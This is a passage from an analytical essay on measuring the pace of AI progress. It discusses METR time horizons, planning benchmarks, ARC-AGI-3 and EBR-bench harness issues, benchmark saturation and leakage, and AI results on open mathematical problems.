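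Estimates beyond that limit, such as Todd's 40 hours for Mythos, are calculated from other test scores by assuming that the old relation between those scores and task length still holds. They therefore add no new evidence about the pace of progress.

METR responded by building harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives results for public models on a set of tasks that included much longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

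Two of the new tasks illustrate the weakness. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show how good models were in 2026, but not how quickly they are improving. Progress from a score of zero is also hard to track, since a model could become much better at designing tests before anyone found one useful.

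### A product of two S-curves

A faster trend since 2023 doesn't rule out a plateau. In their two-technology model, Ge and colleagues give a mechanism by which progress could speed up and then stop:

horizon = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r).

Here b is the quality of the pre-trained base model and r is the quality of reasoning training, which is zero for models without it. Both follow S-curves over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants.

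The "1 +" makes a speed-up possible. A simple product of logistic S-curves can only slow down on a logarithmic scale, because each curve's percentage growth falls from the start. Ge and colleagues' proof covers this simple product, whose doubling time could never shrink from seven months to four. With the 1 added, reasoning contributes very little at first, but its contribution becomes large as r grows, so total growth can speed up for a while before both curves flatten.

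Ge and colleagues fitted the model to data from 15 frontier AI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They estimated that the turning point for base models was 21 November 2024, about a year and a half before the one for reasoning. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off while METR's keeps rising.

The fit itself is weak evidence for S-curves. Ge and colleagues compared this version with one in which b and r grow exponentially, and the S-curves had a mean squared error of 204 against 2,875. But METR's plain exponential is a special case of the exponential version, with γ₂ close to zero, and its error is only 340. A model can't fit worse than its own special case if both are fitted to minimize the same error. Ge and colleagues fitted their versions to success on individual tasks and then compared them by errors in minutes, so the error of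 2,875 is weak evidence against exponential growth. They acknowledge that such comparisons aren't fair.

The two forecasts were almost the same until July 2026, so results from models released before then don't show which was right. But both forecasts seem to have been too low. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's original 137 minutes, it would have reached about six hours in June 2026. Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February, and Mythos Preview reached about 16 or more in April. The new task set accounts for part of the difference, but probably not most of it, since it raised GPT-5's horizon by only about a third.

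Results from 2027 could provide a stronger test. If reasoning reached its turning point, and so half its final level, in June 2026, further improvement in reasoning could at most double the horizon. Base models were past their halfway point, so further improvement in them would less than double it. Together, the two could raise the horizon by less than four times. On METR's recent trend, the horizon would quadruple by about the end of February 2027. But four times a 16-hour horizon is 64 hours, and METR would need many reliable tasks of that length to detect the difference.

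OpenAI has published evidence about base models by reporting how well its models predict text they did not see in training. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* explains that this measure changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then improved from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a large gain by GPT-6.2. The initial lack of change supports Ge and colleagues' account, in which reasoning training kept progress going while base models did not improve. The later gains contradict their assumption that base models follow a single S-curve that was already flattening. The figures come from one company and a small sample of text, and changes in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted them.

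Ge and colleagues could reply that the improvement in base models was one of the breakthroughs that continued growth requires. That would defend their general argument, but not their forecast. If a new S-curve can start whenever progress would otherwise stop, the theory fits both a plateau and continued exponential growth. It can be tested only if someone says in advance which technologies are left and how far each can go. So far there is little sign of the plateau they predicted. The ECI record in November 2026, five months after the turning point they forecast for reasoning, was above the earlier trend.

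### Criticisms of the graph

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial to be strong evidence about real work. A program scores them, they involve no other people or AI agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. METR had listed these differences itself. It reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when the scoring covered the quality of the whole work instead of only what a program could check.

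Witkin is right that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do 12 hours of an employee's work. The people METR timed were also new to each project, and someone who knew it well might have finished much sooner. But a constant gap between the test and real work wouldn't affect the doubling time. If models could always manage real tasks only a tenth as long as METR's, both lengths would double at the same rate.

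The criticism affects the pace only if the gap is changing. Naam argues from company records that the gap is widening, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from March to October. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though with horizons of very different lengths. The growth is therefore less likely to be limited to METR's software tasks, but other automatically scored tests could share the same weakness.

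Witkin's other main criticism is that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the forum user ErnestScribbler tested how much errors in those times could matter. An error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed attempts into account would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%, because METR averages only successful attempts and so leaves out many people who would have needed longer.

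But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor and the slope of the trend stays the same. A bias that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Recent models' true horizons would then be longer, and growth faster, than METR reports. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

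Marcus and Davis question whether human time should be used to measure difficulty at all. A task can take a person a long time because it is intellectually hard or because it involves a lot of typing. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that human time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, and suggests this is because models often have the knowledge for each step but fail to carry out a long sequence of them. Nguyen and Fithian's results partly support the use of human time, since it tracks difficulty well except in the flat stretch.

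After the Mythos result in May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is too low a bar to show that a model is reliable. He also attributed much of the recent gain to tools and harnesses. METR's figures can't rule this out, because METR picks a suitable harness for each model after testing on a small set of practice tasks. The horizon therefore measures the model and its harness together, so better harnesses could hide a slowdown in the models.

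The 50% threshold has a statistical advantage, because a model's results are most informative on tasks it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. METR also publishes the 80% horizon, which has grown at a similar rate. Marcus points out that the existing tasks still leave room for improvement at the 80% level. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of four hours was well within the range METR considers reliable, so the 80% horizon is currently the safer figure for comparing recent models.

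A company would want a success rate well above either threshold before leaving a model unsupervised. If the logistic curve for Opus 4.6 held at every length, the model's horizon would be about five minutes at 95% success and 19 seconds at 99%. These figures are extrapolations, and a few faulty tasks could change them completely. METR says that measuring the 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects that horizon to follow a similar trend but has no measurements to confirm this.

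## Tests of planning

Time horizons don't isolate planning, because METR's software tasks also require knowledge of programming. Researchers in automated planning, a field decades older than language models, use problems that need almost no outside knowledge. Each problem has a starting state, a goal and a list of allowed actions. Every action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow, so a program can check a plan by applying its actions in order and testing whether they reach the goal.

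### A problem with three blocks

The best-known example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists its four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, and unstack it. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can't take a block that has another on top.

Suppose block C sits on block A and block B stands alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

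| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | The hand holds C |
| Put down C | All three blocks are on the table |
| Pick up B | The hand holds B |
| Stack B on C | B is on C |
| Pick up A | The hand holds A |
| Stack A on B | The tower is complete |

The order matters. After the second action, a careless planner could put A on B, which achieves half the goal. But the hand could not then move B onto C without first taking A off again.

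Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, five in 501 and ten in about 59 million. A planner can avoid searching through these arrangements by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up, which takes at most four actions per block. Large Blocksworld problems therefore mainly test whether a model can keep track of where the blocks are through a long list of actions without making a mistake.

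### PlanBench and its disguised version

Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues turned such problems into English for their benchmark PlanBench (2023). Its standard set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved about 35% of them.

Even that figure might have overstated its ability to plan, because a model that has read many descriptions of stacked blocks could assemble a plausible answer from familiar phrases. The benchmark therefore has a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, in which "pick up" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast". *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) explains that the renaming removes verbal cues but leaves the rules unchanged. Both versions are equally hard for a conventional planning program, so a model that does much worse on the disguised one was relying on what the words mean. GPT-4 solved fewer than 5% of the disguised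 problems.

The control is imperfect because a misleading name both removes a clue and requires the model to ignore what a word like "attack" usually means. Later researchers often used random strings instead.

In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati's *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* tested an early version of OpenAI's o1. The model solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The best earlier model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6% of the plain problems, and no earlier model had passed 5% on the disguised ones. In log-odds, o1 gained 3.3 on the plain version and at least 3.1 on the disguised version, so familiar words explain little of its improvement. But it solved only about 24% of larger problems, with six to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps.

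Reasoning models seem to overcome the disguise by reasoning at length. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the open model QwQ-32B typically writes 15,000 to 20,000 tokens before solving a disguised problem, far more than for a plain one.

PlanBench no longer separates the best models well. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four sets of PlanBench problems, two of them disguised, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 75%. By itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did much worse than Gemini 3 Flash, but it solved every problem in three of the four sets inside a system of agents that used a formal planning language. So even a recent model can score low on such a test because of the setup.

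### Language models against planning programs

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set a much harder test of 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, elevator control and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps, while PlanBench's have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The language models had no tools and were compared with conventional planners, which had half an hour per problem. A separate program checked every plan. For the disguised version, the researchers replaced every name with a random string.

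| Solver | Released | Plain problems solved | Disguised problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best planner) | 2023 | 234 | 234 |

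The totals combine very different results across domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner, a domain with repetitive plans, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Rovers, which involves managing resources, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The planners run on a single processor core and usually finish within seconds, while the language models need large clusters of chips. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, but conventional planners are still well ahead at finding the shortest one.

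When the problems were disguised, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer of them, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so it could have drawn on solutions to similar problems in its training data. This seems to have made little difference, because the number of problems it solved fell by seven both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134).

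### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple in June 2025, argued that reasoning models break down on long problems. It tested models on four puzzles that can be enlarged step by step: the Tower of Hanoi, a checker-jumping puzzle, a river crossing and Blocksworld. Reasoning models did better than standard models at medium sizes, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

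In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

Alex Lawsen, writing with Anthropic's Claude Opus, replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test had caused much of the collapse. The models had to write out every move, and the longest solutions didn't fit within their output limits. Some river crossings were also impossible, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three under the puzzle's rules, so any answer counted as a failure. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks, the models wrote one that worked.

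Both flaws were real, but neither explains where the collapse began. At roughly ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for twelve disks, and the models failed with far fewer. They also struggled with river crossings for three pairs, which take only eleven moves. The program appears in many textbooks, so writing it is weak evidence that a model can plan.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, which eased the output limit, but the models still failed at around eight disks. The models solved river crossings that had a solution, even with more than 100 pairs. Crossings that large are possible only if the boat holds at least four people, and then a simple routine works in which two pairs repeatedly cross and one pair comes back. The number of moves is therefore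 a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

Small errors can also produce a sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it solves the six-disk puzzle 53% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. If it gets 99.9% of moves right, it solves the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time. This tenfold cut in the error rate raises the length of plan it can complete half the time from 69 moves to 693. A steady percentage fall in the error rate would therefore produce exponential growth in plan length, much like the growth in time horizons.

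Later results support this explanation for at least some of the failures. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. They gave a small model the strategy and the current position, asked for one move at a time, and removed errors by voting among repeated answers. This setup supplied much of the planning, so the result mainly shows that execution errors can be controlled.

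The comparison by Corrêa and colleagues is better evidence about models working alone. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. DeepSeek-R1, which was also in the Apple study, solved 19 of 45 large Blocksworld problems, and Gemini 3 Pro, released ten months later, solved 35. Shojaee and colleagues found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, but it was not a fixed limit on how far such models could plan.

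### Games without instructions

Unlike all these problems, ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, doesn't give the rules in advance. It consists of small turn-based games in which the player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by experimenting. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs, so a model can't do well by trying everything.

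When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every frontier model scored below 1%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

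Without those features, a model may have to work out the same rules again after each move. On the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. It also used half as many tokens with the adapter on games it solved both ways. Much of Astra's performance on the standard harness therefore depends on how well it keeps useful notes. Keeping notes is part of planning a long project, but OpenAI's own software can help the model do it.

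The same dispute had arisen over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 7.8% on the official harness in July, and OpenAI then claimed that with the memory features turned on, it beat the 30% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standard setup as a fair comparison between companies. A common interface does make models easier to compare, but it can disadvantage a model designed to work differently.

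Mixing the two harnesses makes progress look much faster than it was. The table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, without labelling the harness. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for eight weeks.

By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% with the adapter. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness and 97.7% with the adapter, so the test is saturated when models use the adapter.

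In the replays, GPT-6 Astra plans in a fairly literal sense, inventing a compact notation for each game's rules and writing down sequences of moves before making them. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it won. Instead, models seem either to miss how a game works or to grasp it and then play about as efficiently as a person. However, the games are small, and the same action always has the same effect, which is rarely the case when a plan involves other people.

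### Learning a board game

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models get better at a long game with practice. The game, *Earthborne Rangers*, is a little-known card-based adventure in which the player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. The part that Epoch AI uses takes an experienced person two to four hours. A model plays it ten times and can take notes, but only the last two games count.

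*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, July 2026) reported that models did not improve even over 30 games. All of them scored far below an expert who had completed 20 of 21 objectives. Much of the gap came from fatigue, which uses up the player's cards and so shortens each day in the game. The expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and could play about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points, which left them fewer than eight rounds. They also tried few different decks, although the choice of deck can double the highest possible score. A written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the models had trouble applying a good strategy as well as finding one.

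Two months later, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one very strong card, Epoch AI reports. Earlier models had used the card, but not to its full potential, and the best human player in the tests had relied on it too. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players avoid the problems of travel and fatigue that the benchmark was meant to test. The ban makes sense for that purpose, but finding such a strategy is also a form of planning, and the new scores no longer reflect it.

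According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models since Astra have beaten the median person on average and occasionally matched the best. They have also begun to learn from practice. Epoch AI measures this by comparing a model's score after eight practice games with its score without practice. The difference was about zero or negative in July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other frontier models gained two or three.

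A chart of EBR-bench scores would still be a poor guide to the pace of progress, because Epoch AI changed its method several times between July and September. It first averaged the scores from the last fifth of a model's games and later took the better score from the last two. If scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of two objectives, that change alone adds about one objective to a model's score. Changing how much text a model could hold before condensing it moved GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points, or almost three objectives.

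### Too few points to measure a change of rate

PlanBench clearly shows a jump in 2024. On plain Blocksworld, the log-odds of success rose by about 1.1 in the 16 months from GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 405B, then by 3.3 in the two months to o1. But o1 already scored close to the maximum, so the test can't show how fast reasoning models improved afterwards.

The competition problems do better, because even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed almost a third of them. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out about six and a half months apart:

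| Period | Gain in log-odds, plain | Gain in log-odds, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.48 | 0.90 |

Progress was slightly slower in the second period on the plain problems and slightly faster on the disguised ones. With 360 problems, chance could easily account for both differences. These figures are consistent with a constant rate since early 2025, but also with a moderate speed-up or slowdown. Corrêa and colleagues didn't test OpenAI's o1 or o3, either of which might have set an earlier record and changed the comparison.

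The same data can't show whether reasoning models improve faster than their predecessors did, because GPT-3.5 solved nothing and a score of zero gives no starting point for a trend. They do show a large gap between models with and without reasoning training. GPT-4.1, which has none, came out three months after DeepSeek-R1 and solved 20 plain problems, while R1 solved 157.

The best score on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness rose from 0.5% in March to 30% in late July, 63% in early September and 79% in November. This looks like a surge followed by a slowdown, but steady progress can produce the same curve on a percentage scale, especially if the games are about equally hard to understand. The record also covers only eight months.

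A test with several levels of difficulty would be more informative. Epoch AI's SpireClimb, from October 2026, uses the card game *Slay the Spire*, which frontier models could barely win a few months earlier. Epoch AI reports that they now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, so the harder settings can still measure progress after the easy ones stop being useful.

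## Hard reasoning tests, open mathematical problems and forecasting contests

Some tests that experts expected to stay hard for AI for years did so for less than two. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, treats this turnover as an indirect sign that AI capabilities are accelerating. Scores have certainly risen very fast, but how long a test stays hard also depends on how its makers chose the questions and what developers trained their models to do.

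### Three tests meant to be hard

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize launched in March 2025, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% by November 2026.

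FrontierMath began in November 2024 with 300 unpublished problems in three tiers, and the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. henry (2026) recalls in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that the mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest tier might remain too difficult for AI for several more years. Epoch AI added a fourth tier of 50 problems in July 2025. The professors and postdocs who wrote them typically spent some weeks on a small piece of research, then turned the result into a question whose answer a program can check. The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch AI warned that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the only problem that no model had solved before.

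Humanity's Last Exam, from January 2025, has 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the natural sciences, engineering and the humanities. Jedlička reports that frontier models often scored below 10% in early tests and had passed 40% by June 2026.

In log-odds, the best score rose by about 6.6 on ARC-AGI-2 in 18 months, by about the same on FrontierMath Tier 4 in 14 months, and by roughly 2 on Humanity's Last Exam in about 17 months. Models from the same few companies set all these records, so the differences must come from the tests or the skills they require. Scores rise much faster on a test whose questions are all about equally hard than on one that mixes easy and hard questions. So none of these rates measures progress in reasoning as a whole.

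### Whether tests are wearing out faster

The comparison also includes two older tests and a coding test. GLUE covers basic understanding of sentences, and MMLU is the multiple-choice exam with the faulty answer key. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real problems that users of open-source software have reported.

| Test | Launch | State of the test | Months from launch |
|---|---|---|---|
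| GLUE | April 2018 | Stopped separating the best models around 2020 | About 24 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | Stopped separating the best models in 2024 | About 48 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 97.0% in July 2026 | 23 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Above 40% in June 2026, not saturated | More than 17 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 95.8% in November 2026 | At most 20 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 97.6% in September 2026 | 14 |

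*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), the source of the lifespans for GLUE and MMLU, concludes that benchmark turnover has accelerated. But its figures are two years for GLUE, four for MMLU and about two for SWE-bench Verified. Lifespans have shortened since MMLU, but GLUE, released in 2018, lasted about as long as the tests of 2024 and early 2025.

A list of saturated tests will also show newer tests lasting less time, even if the pace of saturation has not changed. By early December 2026, a test launched in July 2025 could have lasted at most 17 months, so it can be on the list only if it was saturated within that time. The list leaves out tests from the same year that have not been saturated, so the table should include Humanity's Last Exam.

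Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 42.9% of those less than two years old, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Most of the new tests could therefore still separate the best models. Finding out whether tests now saturate faster would require comparing new tests with older ones at the same age, but the study measured saturation at only one point in time.

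A test's setup can matter more than its age. Models using their developers' own memory features had little room left to improve on ARC-AGI-3 after only six months, but models on the standard harness still had room to improve after eight.

### A constant rate that looks like a surge

Kaliaperumal fitted a straight line to the log-odds of 14 scores on SWE-bench Verified between October 2024 and July 2026. On that line, the odds of fixing a problem multiply by about 5.8 every year. At that steady rate, a score would climb from 15% to 85% in about two years, which looks like a surge when scores are shown as percentages.

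If progress is steady, the fitted rate also determines how long a test lasts. The number of years is the difference in log-odds between the test's first and last scores, divided by 1.76, the natural logarithm of 5.8.

| Best score at launch | Years until the best score is 95% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.6 |
| 1% | 4.3 |
| 10% | 2.9 |
| 40% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 0.9 |

Test makers can therefore make a test last several times as long through their choice of questions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch, and describes a test that starts at 80% as already dead. Even within the recommended range, a test's expected life varies from about three years to more than five and a half.

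A low starting score should make a test last longer, so the short lifespans of the newest tests are harder to explain. Models went from 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in a year and a half, which would have taken almost four years at SWE-bench Verified's rate. MMLU lasted about four years even though it began much higher, with GPT-3 at 43.9%. This contrast is the best argument for acceleration based on test lifespans, but it compares different kinds of test, since MMLU mixes school-level and professional questions from dozens of subjects and ARC-AGI-2 has one kind of puzzle.

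SWE-bench Verified scores didn't follow the fitted line closely. The record rose from 49.0% in October 2024 to 72.5% in May 2025, 76.8% in November 2025 and 97.0% in July 2026. In log-odds, those gains are 1.0, 0.2 and 2.3, compared with 1.0, 0.9 and 1.2 at the constant rate. Progress apparently slowed in the second half of 2025 and then became much faster.

The slow stretch shows how a pause can look like a plateau. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) collected scores up to March 2026 and found the top five coding models within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, at around 80%. The same models were 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Four months later the coding record was 97%, so 80% had not been the limit of either the models or the test.

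The later surge is less certain than it looks. Kaliaperumal's series mixes scores that companies published with scores from independent testers, who used their own harness. Small differences in score near the top of the scale also become large differences in log-odds. If the final score had been 93% instead of 97%, the last gain would have been 1.4 in log-odds, close to the constant rate.

Some of the climb to 97% may also have come from training that taught models which answers the test accepts. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, of the tasks models failed most often, many reject programs that work correctly, so a model that fixed every problem properly would lose marks on them. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected how much of the relevant software a model had seen in training.

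### Training for the test, and leaked questions

Developers have a reason to train for a famous test, even if they never see its questions. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored about four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3. On Witness, another puzzle test with unpublished questions, it did no better than Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to Kaliaperumal. Anthropic may have trained the model on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. But the two tests may also require different skills, so we can't tell from the Witness result alone how much of the gain was specific to ARC-AGI-3.

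Leaks are easier to check for, because test makers can keep some questions secret. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in use in 2025, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 secret. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two runs. It solved five of the 20 secret problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%). If OpenAI's access had helped much, GPT-5 Pro should have done better on the problems OpenAI had, although eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small effect.

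The same reasoning applies more strongly to GPT-6 Astra. Tier 4 now has only about 40 problems, so Astra's score of 97.6% means it failed roughly one. Unless Epoch AI has since released the secret problems, Astra must have solved nearly all of those too.

Keeping a test's questions private doesn't stop developers from training on similar problems or models from getting better. As one would expect, private tests had saturated about as much as public ones in the sample of Akhtar and colleagues, although only four of the 60 tests were private. A high score on a private test is good evidence that the model can solve such problems, but the time it took to reach that score still depends on how much effort developers put into that kind of problem.

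Models can also reach a correct answer without solving the problem as its author intended. According to henry, Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved Tier 4 problem, told Epoch AI that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

Errors in FrontierMath's problems complicate its record more than leaks do. After OpenAI found more mistakes than expected, Epoch AI used two models to flag suspicious problems and had mathematicians check them. The resulting revision, in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If each of those errors made a right answer count as wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the old version. Low early scores barely change, because a model that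 solved 5% of the original set would have solved about 8% of the sound problems. But a graph that joins old scores to new ones will show an extra rise in June 2026 caused by the corrections, not by better models.

New questions protect a test better than secret ones. The First Proof project gives AI systems research problems that they can't have seen before. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best model in June 2026 solved six out of ten problems, fewer than top mathematicians could. With only ten problems, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A new batch may also be easier or harder than the last, so comparing scores between batches doesn't measure progress unless something else stays fixed.

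### Open mathematical problems

Unsolved problems have no answers to leak, and a collection of them has no practical maximum score. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten major open problems, produced by an early version of Astra. The solutions include a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and the first known example of a non-sofic group.

In the same month, Anthropic reported progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on a single line. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), an employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to try to prove it. The model generated more than 600 ideas, coordinated about 60 other agents, and proved that more than 66% of these zeros lie on the line. The best earlier result was about 42%. In November, AI helped to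 prove the hypothesis itself.

OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. It took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

These results show that by late 2026 the best systems could find long, correct arguments that experts had failed to find for decades. A test with a fixed set of answers could not have shown this, because whoever writes it must already know the answers.

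The dates of the results are a much poorer guide to the pace of progress, partly because a problem can remain unsolved when nobody has asked a capable model. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* notes that after OpenAI announced its results, two models already on the market, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, also proved that non-sofic groups exist. A graph of solved problems would show that advance as Astra's, in August, although earlier models had been capable of it.

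Spending also varied widely. The tokens for all ten of OpenAI's August solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices. Anthropic's work on the zeta function took about 31 million tokens, and the Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 billion, some 4,000 times as many. The Navier–Stokes run cost several million dollars, according to an outside estimate. The advance from August to September therefore reflects a much larger budget as well as any improvement in the models.

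Companies usually don't publish their failures. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems in August without success. If a company reports five solutions one month and ten the next, readers who don't know the number of attempts can't tell whether the model improved or the company tried twice as many times. Earlier human work also affects when a model solves a problem. Before OpenAI's run, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method for showing that fluids driven by a rougher force can break down.

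Even progress on a single problem has no natural scale. The share of zeta zeros known to lie on the critical line went from 42% to 66%, but these percentages don't measure how hard the proofs are. Because each percentage is a limiting proportion, a proof for 100% of the zeros would still allow exceptions, and one exception would make the Riemann hypothesis false.

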